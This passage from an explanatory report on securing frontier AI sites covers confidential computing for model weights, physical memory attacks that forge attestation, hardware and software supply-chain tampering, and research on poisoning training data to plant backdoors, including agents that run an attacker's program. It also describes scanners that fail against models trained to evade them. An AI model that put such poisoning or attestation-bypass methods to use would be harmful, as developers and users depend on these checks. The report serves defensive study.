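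Isolation also slows software updates. Haigh advises organizations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, but an air-gapped site has to screen each update, sign it and carry it in, and RAND's center is meant to run software that doesn't change. RAND proposes keeping features to a minimum and proving the most important components correct. This is realistic for a guard or the core of a very small operating system. The formally verified core that Daughety and colleagues use, seL4, has roughly 10,000 lines of code. The Linux kernel, which runs most AI servers, has more than 30 million, so a site that uses it will have to keep bringing in updates.

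## What protects the chips if an attacker can touch them?

Once an attacker can touch the chips, any remaining protection has to come from the hardware. A developer that rents computers in someone else's data center can't choose the guards or vet the technicians. The building's owner can open any server, and a government with power over that owner can order it to do so. Even at the developer's own site, an intruder may get past the doors and reach a rack.

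Most of the protection depends on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a running program and its memory from the rest of the machine. A TEE is also called an enclave, and "confidential computing" means using one to protect data during a computation. An administrator can normally read anything in a server's memory, but not the contents of a TEE.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a design for running an AI model this way. The design assumes that an attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE.

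### From a key in the chip to a running model

The protection is a chain of five steps, and a failure at any step undermines those that follow.

1. **A key fixed in hardware.** The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key that ordinary software can't read, and issues a certificate that lets others recognize the processor's signature.
2. **Measured start-up.** Before the machine runs each program, it computes a hash of the program and adds it to a running record.
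3. **Attestation.** The hardware signs a report containing that record and a new public key, which the enclave has just created.
4. **Key release.** A separate key server checks the signature and compares the record with that of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the model's decryption key so that only this enclave can read it.
5. **Isolated computation.** The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.

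The record in the second step follows a simple rule, in which H is the hash function:

New record = H(old record, H(next program))

Each value depends on everything that ran before it. A malicious program can't erase the record that it was loaded, because it would need to find another input that gives the right result, which a good hash function makes practically impossible.

The weights can stay in ordinary cloud storage until an enclave needs them, since a thief would get only the encrypted file. With a cipher such as AES-GCM, which also checks integrity, decryption fails if anyone has changed even one bit of the file. But the cipher can't detect changes made before encryption. Decryption would also succeed on an old version of the model encrypted with the same key, so the enclave needs to check the version.

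None of these protections keeps the service available. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, programs under the building owner's control start the enclave and carry all its traffic, so the owner can stop the service at any time.

### Who trusts whom

The design has three parties, and each treats the other two as possible attackers.

| Party | What it wants | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
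| Model owner | To keep the weights and the model's structure secret | The chip makers, the enclave program and the key server |
| Data owner (the user) | To keep requests and answers secret | The chip makers and the enclave program |
| Service provider (often a cloud company) | To host the model while assuring the others that it can't see their secrets | The enclave program, which must not leak its customers' data |

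The parties can trust the enclave program because they can all inspect it. It contains no secrets, only instructions for loading and running a model. Each party can also compile the source code and compare the result with the program that the attestation report describes.

Choosing where to put the key server is harder. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account could decrypt the weights after a simple edit to the access rules. A server on the model owner's premises avoids that problem, but the owner must build it securely and connect it over an outside network. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's 2024 report calls for a key that the TEE generates and never releases. This is difficult with some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage.

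For especially dangerous models, the white paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights, so that an attacker who has the right password has far fewer chances to use it. The owner must also withdraw permission from old enclave programs. Otherwise, an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation with it and receive the key.

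Accelerators complicate the design because they are separate from the main processor. Some have their own trusted execution environment (TEE). The weights can then travel encrypted to the accelerator, or a TEE on the main processor can decrypt them and re-encrypt them for the accelerator. If the accelerator has no TEE, engineers can attach it to the main processor's TEE, but data then travels between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not consider this arrangement fully secure.

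### Four attacks on memory

The chain is secure only if the processor protects its memory. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers broke that protection with four attacks, each of which required attaching a small device to the server's memory.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the secret key that an Intel processor used for attestation. This took about 45 minutes, according to *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM let researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham read and change memory that its SGX technology was protecting.

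Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. In October 2025 the WireTap researchers published TEE.fail, which works on DDR5, the current generation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. They used the stolen attestation keys to defeat Nvidia's protection, so AI work could run outside any TEE and still pass Nvidia's checks. The accelerator's security depended partly on the processor next to it, so they didn't need to break into the accelerator itself.

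A forged attestation report is worse than a single compromised server because the key server releases the decryption key for the weights to any machine whose report passes its checks. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could therefore impersonate a protected machine and receive the weights.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, is the attack most relevant to tampering. It discards some of a server's memory updates without any warning, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were new. On machines with Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, the researchers read another customer's protected memory and then restored it, leaving no sign in that customer's attestation report. They also made their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one, although they could have put any backdoor in it. A saboteur could use this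 to serve users an altered model from a machine that appeared genuine.

| Attack | Protection broken | Memory | Cost of equipment | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on 3rd-generation Xeon processors | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Particle.news |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, on 3rd-generation Xeon processors, and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The Hacker News |
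| DDRop | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The new figures don't include the months of expert work behind each attack, but the DDRop team released its designs and software, so later attackers don't have to repeat its work. The equipment for all four attacks is within the $1,000 budget that RAND's scale assigns to an amateur.

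Getting to the server is harder. The attacker also needs control of its software, as Schneier (2025) notes for TEE.fail in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A hostile building owner already has physical and software access, while an outsider must break in and hack the server, or recruit a technician. But the visit can be short. The article Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, which is less than the five minutes the SL5 draft gives guards to respond. An attacker can install the DDRop device in minutes and do the rest through software.

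### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD responded to all four attacks in much the same way, saying their products were never meant to withstand someone with physical access to the memory. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public listing for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It took the same position on a later attack in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

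The companies had published these limits in advance. But De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to every server it runs. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, aims more modestly to make an attack by the machine's operator not worth the cost or effort. That may be realistic for ordinary business data, but when the parts for the attack cost $159, it is much less convincing for the weights of a leading model.

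AMD has sometimes fixed flaws that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that requires physical access and lists updates that AMD released in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD also issued firmware updates for Fabricked, a software-only attack that reads protected memory and forges attestation reports. AMD seems to issue fixes when new firmware can solve the problem. New firmware can't fix Battering RAM, as the researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek, and DDRop has no simple software patch either.

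So a developer that installs updates quickly can reasonably use a TEE to protect against hackers who come in over the network, but it still depends on the honesty of the people who run the building.

### Attestation doesn't show where a machine is

*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a tightly guarded data center makes these attacks much harder. The model owner therefore needs to know that an attestation report came from a server in such a data center, not from one on an attacker's workbench.

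An ordinary attestation report identifies the hardware and software but not their location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could show a user a valid report from a genuine server while diverting the connection to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected working systems, including one Meta built for WhatsApp.

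Intel suggests that server owners prove which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for them. A key server could then refuse any machine that isn't at an approved site. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless, but one stolen from a server at an approved site would still work.

### Memory that can detect old data

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value under the same key. *TEE Anchor* identifies this as a main cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. A remedy would have to stop an attacker from learning anything by comparing encrypted values over time. It would also have to provide integrity and freshness, where freshness means that the processor rejects an old value even if it was once genuine.

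De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook whose pages have no numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old line still reads normally.

An engineer can add integrity and freshness by storing a short tag with each block of data:

Tag = MAC(key, address, counter, data)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a kind of fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. The counter goes up by one at every write, so an old block no longer matches the current counter. The processor has to protect the counters too, or an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data.

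There are too many counters to keep inside the processor. A server with one terabyte of memory has about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and an eight-byte counter for each would take up 125 gigabytes. The usual solution is a tree in which each counter protects eight counters below it, and only the top one must stay on the chip. A terabyte needs a tree of about 12 levels, so in the worst case a single read requires a dozen further checks.

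Intel's early version of SGX for personal computers used such a tree, which needed seven levels to cover only about 128 megabytes of protected memory. *TEE Anchor* notes that this version resisted attacks of this kind because its encryption changed at every write. Intel gave up that protection when it extended SGX to the much larger memories of servers.

Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors offer partial protection through an optional integrity-checking mode, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but an attacker could still forge the attestation report for their own virtual machine. Complete protection would need new processors, and customers would have to accept slower memory.

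AI accelerators avoid part of the problem because their fast memory sits in the same package as the chip, with no slot where an attacker could insert a device. Reaching the memory would take laboratory equipment and would probably destroy some chips. This makes access difficult, but a state with a billion-dollar budget has good enough laboratories that it could attempt it.

### Links between accelerators

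A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so its weights and intermediate results constantly cross the cables and circuit boards between chips. An intruder who could reach an unencrypted link might copy or alter this traffic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their paper and treated the accelerator as a single device.

Encrypting the links requires each chip to attest to the others and agree on keys. If every pair in a rack of 72 accelerators had its own key, the rack would need 72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 keys, and replacing one accelerator would require 71 new keys. Automating this is easy. It is harder to build encryption circuits that keep up with terabytes per second without delaying the computation. The receiving chip also needs to check a message counter, or an attacker could replay old traffic, much as DDRop brings back old memory contents.

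### Enclosures that erase their keys

A different approach is to detect the intruder's hands. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the devices or programs that store keys and encrypt data), has four levels. Their physical requirements come roughly to this:

| Level | Physical protection of a hardware module |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering afterwards |
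| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secret keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of a breach from any direction, with immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Level 2 is little help against a three-minute attack unless someone inspects the seals soon afterwards. Levels 3 and 4 are more useful because the device responds without waiting for a guard. However, a certificate covers only the module, so a server can contain a Level 3 key store and still have ordinary memory slots that anybody can reach by removing the lid.

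Companies such as IBM have sold small cards for banks and governments that were certified at Level 4 under the previous edition of the standard. Protecting a whole AI server in the same way would be difficult. A security card uses a few tens of watts, while a leading accelerator uses more than 1,000, and a sensor mesh wrapped around the server would have to leave room for coolant pipes and thick cables. Putting sensors on the server's lid or on the rack would be more practical.

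Erasing the decryption key immediately makes every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, even if the weights fill terabytes. But while the model is running, the accelerators also hold an unencrypted copy in memory. An accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second could in principle overwrite all of its memory in about 0.04 seconds. It would need a small reserve of energy to do this if the intruder had already cut the power.

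Erasing the keys defends well against theft, but a saboteur could set off the sensors on purpose to stop the computation. If a key server elsewhere still holds the keys, the owner loses the time it takes to inspect the machines and reload the model. If the only key was inside the TEE, as RAND's stricter rule implies, the owner could lose that encrypted copy for good. An owner who fears sabotage therefore needs a second protected copy, which a thief could also target.

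### When thousands of machines fail routinely

A bank may open its security module once in several years, but an AI data center constantly repairs its servers. Meta's Llama 3 training run, mentioned earlier, had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day on about 2,000 servers. If we assume that half of those interruptions required someone to open a server, technicians would have had to switch off tamper sensors about four times a day, and any one of those visits would be enough for a technician recruited by an attacker.

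Sensors also give false alarms. Suppose each of 10,000 servers gives one every ten years, which would be very good for a switch exposed to heat and vibration. The site would still have 1,000 a year, or 2.7 a day. If each stopped a training run for half an hour, the developer would lose about 6 per cent of its computing time. If the site had one real attack a year, more than 99.9 per cent of alarms would be false, so guards might start to ignore them, as guards did at Y-12.

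The owner could require two different sensors to detect tampering before the server erases anything. This would remove nearly all the false alarms, unless something like an earthquake triggered both sensors. But an intruder could then prevent erasure by defeating only one of them. A graded response seems better. One alarm could remove the server from the job, block new keys from reaching it and alert the guards, and the training run could continue on a spare. Two alarms together would trigger erasure.

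Technicians could also stop opening servers in the data hall. They could erase a faulty server's keys, swap in a spare machine, and repair the faulty one in a separate room. The repaired machine would have to pass inspection and attestation before it returned. This requires more spare machines, but the sensors in the hall could stay on.

### What accelerators offered in late 2026

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI accelerators with the H100. In this mode, the H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor, disables debugging features that could reveal data, and signs attestation reports. It doesn't encrypt the memory in its own package, because Nvidia considers that memory adequately protected by being inside the package. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators. Nvidia advertises Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin,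 as the first to extend confidential computing across an entire rack of processors, accelerators and links.

Intel (2026) similarly claims that TDX Connect, which joins an accelerator to a protected virtual machine, gives AI workloads "end-to-end protection". But Intel's threat model still excludes the attacks above. An encrypted path to the accelerator doesn't help much if an intruder can forge the attestation report of the machine at the other end.

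Some of the other systems are hard for outsiders to check. *OpenPcc* (2026) complains that Google's Private AI Compute is closed-source, without even a compiled program to inspect, and that Anthropic's white paper came without a working implementation. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to prevent access by its own operators, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a review of that claim by the security company NCC Group.

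The white paper also lists what RAND expects of a TEE at SL4 and SL5. The enclave's code must be specified, audited and signed in advance, and the TEE must create and keep the key to the weights and resist physical attack. A determined developer could probably meet the requirements for code and keys with existing technology. But no developer can show that mainstream server processors resist physical attack while the processors' makers exclude it from their threat models.

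Protections for training are less developed than those for inference. The white paper covers only inference, although it notes that developers may want to keep the most dangerous models' weights inside TEEs from the start of training, so that even their own staff can't access them. Training requires many more chips working together, its software changes often, and it writes new weights throughout the run, so a single approved program that never changes doesn't suit it well.

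The SL5 draft relies on the security of the room as well as the chip. NVLink connects chips within a rack, so encrypting it doesn't settle the draft's open question about long-distance links. The draft also notes that AI data centers may need extra secure-room rules, a gap that matters here because technicians regularly have to open racks full of accelerators.

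## How is tampering caught in the hardware, software and data brought in?

An attacker can tamper with an AI site without breaking in, by altering hardware, software or data before the operator brings it in. The operator of a large data center receives thousands of servers, installs software from hundreds of outside developers, and may train models on text from millions of websites. Guards and locked doors don't stop any of this, because it is allowed in, so the operator has to inspect it.

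### Servers and chips

Someone can alter a server at the factory or in transit. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how NSA staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, opened the boxes and installed surveillance tools before sending the equipment on. A saboteur could use the same opportunity. In September 2024, thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israeli agents had hidden explosives in them before delivery. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport scanners when they arrived and found nothing suspicious.

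Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The testers check that the server can't read the chip's protected memory, that the chip's attestation reports are valid, and that the chip refuses unsigned firmware. Critical hardware also needs a physical inspection before first use and at intervals afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An X-ray can show an extra part on a circuit board or a chip of the wrong size inside a package. Electrical tests can expose a counterfeit that uses more current or responds more slowly than the genuine part.

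Sampling works well against widespread tampering and badly against a few altered chips. If inspectors choose at random and always recognize an altered chip when they test it, then:

P(finding at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − share tested)^(number altered)

For a delivery of 10,000 accelerators, this gives:

| Altered chips | 100 tested | 1,000 tested | 3,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
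| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A saboteur who needs only one altered chip therefore has a 99 per cent chance of getting it past a test of 100 chips. An attacker who corrupts the design changes every chip, so any sample will contain the change, but inspectors then have no clean chip to compare it with.

The inspectors also won't always recognize an altered chip. A leading accelerator has more than 100 billion transistors, and the X-ray machines that factories use for inspection are far too coarse to show individual ones. Electrical tests can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. If only one particular 64-bit number activated a hidden circuit, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

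An electron microscope can detect changes to a chip more reliably. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared microscope images of four chips with design files that differed from the chips in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four, and today's accelerators have much smaller features. The method also destroys the chip it examines and requires the design files, which a chip maker is unlikely to give its customers.

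A buyer therefore has to rely heavily on the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want chip makers to guard against tampering from design to delivery, screen staff who work on critical parts, and pass the same requirements on to subcontractors. The US government has a Trusted Foundry program of approved chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract, and according to the draft, it will probably help with only some components.

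Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for an attacker to know which one to target, but it also gives the attacker more chances. If each of two suppliers has an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised (an invented figure), the chance that at least one is compromised is about 4 per cent, and the chance that both are is 0.04 per cent. Using two suppliers therefore helps when an attacker has to defeat both products, as with the SL5 draft's paired encryptors, or when the site can keep running on one supplier's machines, but it increases the risk when a single bad component can ruin the whole computation. Developers have little choice of AI chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading ones, including Nvidia's and AMD's.

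### Software packages

The SL5 draft's list of approved, signed programs for Weight Enclaves doesn't keep out a program that was already malicious when the developer approved it.

Reproducible builds help catch some tampering with software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build system turns it into the program that computers run. If the build is reproducible, anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. A mismatch shows that somebody changed the program after the programmers wrote the source code. In 2020, attackers broke into the build system of the American software company SolarWinds and added malicious code there. The company signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. An independent rebuild from the clean source code would have produced a different file.

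Many programs aren't reproducible, because build systems often insert details such as the date. Some of Nvidia's essential AI software is closed-source, so customers can't rebuild it at all. A reproducible build also doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source.

A malicious package can spread quickly if many programs use it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports that Endor Labs, a security company, counted more than 95 million downloads a month. The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. According to an advisory circulated by Openwall (2026), this exposed a secret token for publishing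 new releases, which the attackers used to upload the malicious versions.

Both malicious versions of LiteLLM stole passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts. Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malicious code in the first version ran only when a program used LiteLLM, while installing the second was enough to trigger it. The AI company FutureSearch (2026) found the attack after a code editor plugin installed LiteLLM automatically.

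The malware was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* describes a mistake in the malware that made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed. According to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, FutureSearch noticed the problem 56 minutes after the second version appeared. The attackers then flooded the public discussion with spam and used the maintainers' accounts to close it. PyPI blocked the package less than two hours after the discovery.

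LiteLLM gives a longer period of possible exposure, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. At the average rate, the package would get about 700,000 downloads in those hours. This is not a count of victims, because many projects stay on an older version and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

PyPI accepted the files because the attackers had a genuine publishing token. Comparing the files with the public source code would have revealed the tampering, since FutureSearch found no matching release there. Developers who had pinned the package's exact version and hash were safe unless they updated that day. In its later *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM published hashes of the releases it had audited and announced a new release system with isolated environments.

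In an air-gapped network the malware couldn't have sent the stolen passwords to anyone, but it could still have crashed the machines. A site that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided it. But a short wait wouldn't have been enough in 2024, when a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, went unnoticed for about five weeks. The engineer Andres Freund found it because logins were taking half a second too long. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

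### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

An attacker can also plant documents in the training data, which is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' long-held assumption that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as data sets grew.

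Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger, and counted an increase in unpredictability of 50 on their scale as a successful attack.

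With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may make up for the dilution.

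The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In this case, the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results don't show that 250 documents could sabotage a leading commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

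In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in fully trained models. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. An ordinary-looking file path triggered the backdoor, which made the agent download and run an attacker's program. When 0.1 per cent of the initial training data was poisoned, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. It performed normally on standard tests, so they did not reveal the backdoor.

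That experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with a different trigger that was less effective to begin with, the agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of requests. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through public comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled. When they simulated planting text there, 71.9 per cent of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of that passed the usual quality filters:

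0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and nearly 400 million to place 500,000. The smaller number seems feasible with automated software, but the larger one would be very hard to reach unnoticed. An attacker who controls a source the developer already trusts has better odds. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data.

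The two 2026 papers differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 92.7 per cent for the largest. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another, and later training removed more of this bias from larger models. The results may differ because Graf and colleagues tested a mild preference, while Hu and colleagues tested a specific command. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it's unclear which result applies better to those.

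### The staging area

The SL5 draft requires all outside data to go first into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens it for poisoned text and other content meant to manipulate a model. Data that passes can move inside, while anything suspicious or ambiguous goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The rules cover training text, prompts, images, audio, code and configuration files, with stricter screening for the riskiest kinds.

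The developer must also record which version of the screening software checked each item. If the software improves, staff can then rescan old data and find out whether a model has already been trained on harmful data.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require developers to use the staging area anyway and to pay for research into better detection.

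Even a good filter may let through too many poisoned documents. One that removed 99 per cent of them would still leave 250 if an attacker got 25,000 into the staging area. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, with no strange formatting for a filter to detect. Human reviewers wouldn't catch any that the software let through, because they see only the documents it sets aside.

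False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would be 15 billion documents if each had 1,000 tokens. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000 would send 15 million to the reviewers. At two minutes per document, the review would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers could realistically check only a sample, so the developer would have to discard most of the flagged documents unread.

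A developer can reduce the problem by using less anonymous web text and more material from known sources. It can also record a hash of every file when collecting it, so that it can detect if anyone later swaps the file, though this won't detect whether the original was already poisoned.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

If poisoned data gets through, the developer can still examine the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for likely triggers. It works partly because models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor and to react to incomplete versions of the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms.

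The scanner needs access to the weights, which the developer has. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft found triggers harder to reconstruct when the response varies, as with a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure programs, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Other methods have had partial success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close to a known trigger, but none activated the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the weights without running the model. But the method's final ranking failed on models trained specifically to defeat it, and Khilar had no remedy. The models were also very small by current standards. A clean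 scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the attacker could have practised against the same scanner.

### Signing weights and checkpoints

Once training has produced the weights, the developer needs to know that nobody changes them in storage. The usual method has four steps:

1. A program divides the file into pieces and computes a hash of each.
2. It lists the hashes together with the model's name and version.
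3. The developer signs the list with a secret key, preferably one that never leaves a secure device.
4. Before loading the model, each machine checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

Changing even one number in the weights changes the hash, so the machine rejects the file. The check is fast enough for routine use. A processor core hashing 2 gigabytes per second would take about eight minutes to check a terabyte, and 100 cores would take five seconds. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models in April 2025.

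Checkpoints are harder to protect because the system saves them throughout the training run. Two custodians can approve the signature on a finished model, but they can't be available to approve every checkpoint. The training system has to sign checkpoints automatically with a key it holds, so an intruder who controls that system can have altered checkpoints signed too. The developer can limit the damage by including the hash of the previous checkpoint in each new record and keeping the records on a separate machine that never deletes anything. The intruder then can't secretly rewrite earlier checkpoints. If the developer knows when the attack began, it can return to a checkpoint from before then, but it loses all later training.

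A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are harmless. If a model learned a backdoor from poisoned data, the developer will sign it in good faith and every machine will accept it. Models from other companies need the same caution. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model file, so that loading the model runs the malware. Malware scanners can look for this, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights.

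Hashes of stored files can't detect changes in an accelerator's memory after the model has loaded. An operator can reload the weights regularly or compare the copy in memory with the original.

### Faulty chips that look like sabotage

A chip can also corrupt the weights while computing them, before anyone signs them. This can happen without an attacker, through the silent data corruption described earlier. In 2021, Meta's engineers reported a case in which one processor core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The core did most other calculations correctly.

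Such errors are common enough to affect large training runs. Google's Gemini team wrote in 2023 that it expected one to disrupt training every week or two. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its 54-day Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, though this counts only the errors that engineers noticed. Jeffrey Ma and colleagues studied faulty machines from Amazon's data centers in 2025 and found that most of the errors were small, but models trained on those machines could still end up with different weights from models trained on healthy ones.

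If a site normally has six such errors in a training run and they occur independently, about a quarter of runs will have eight or more by chance. Two extra errors caused by a saboteur would therefore not stand out. Only about 2 per cent of runs would have twelve or more by chance, so that many would justify an investigation, though the cause might still be a bad batch of chips.

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work on another machine and compare the answers. Repeating a random 1 per cent of training steps adds about 1 per cent to the computation. This has a 1 per cent chance of catching a saboteur who corrupts a single step, and a 95 per cent chance of catching one who corrupts 300. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, so engineers must first make the calculation exactly repeatable, which can slow training.

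Comparing results from two machines will not reveal a fault they share. If an attacker has altered a chip's design, two copies of the chip will give the same wrong answer. A chip from another supplier would avoid this, but it may round numbers differently. Engineers would then have to allow for small differences, and a careful saboteur could stay within that allowance.

Rerunning a job on other machines can also help identify the cause of errors. If the errors stop on another machine, the original chip is probably at fault, whether from a defect or from tampering. If they continue on healthy machines from several suppliers, the software or the data is a more likely source. A site that suspects sabotage should keep the faulty chip for examination, even if it would normally return it to the manufacturer for a replacement.

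## What protects a data center from air attack and loss of power?

A drone can stop a data center without getting past its guards, logins or inspections. Most owners worried little about this until 2026, when Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers from the air. The buildings they hit mostly ran ordinary cloud services and were much smaller than the largest AI sites, but like those sites they depended on power, cooling and cables.

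### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centers into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones. The zones in a region are isolated from one another but no more than 100 kilometres apart (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). If a data center fails, others nearby can usually take over its work.

Iranian drones struck the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at a site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In a notice of 2 March, which appears in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had struck close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the structures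 and interrupted the power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

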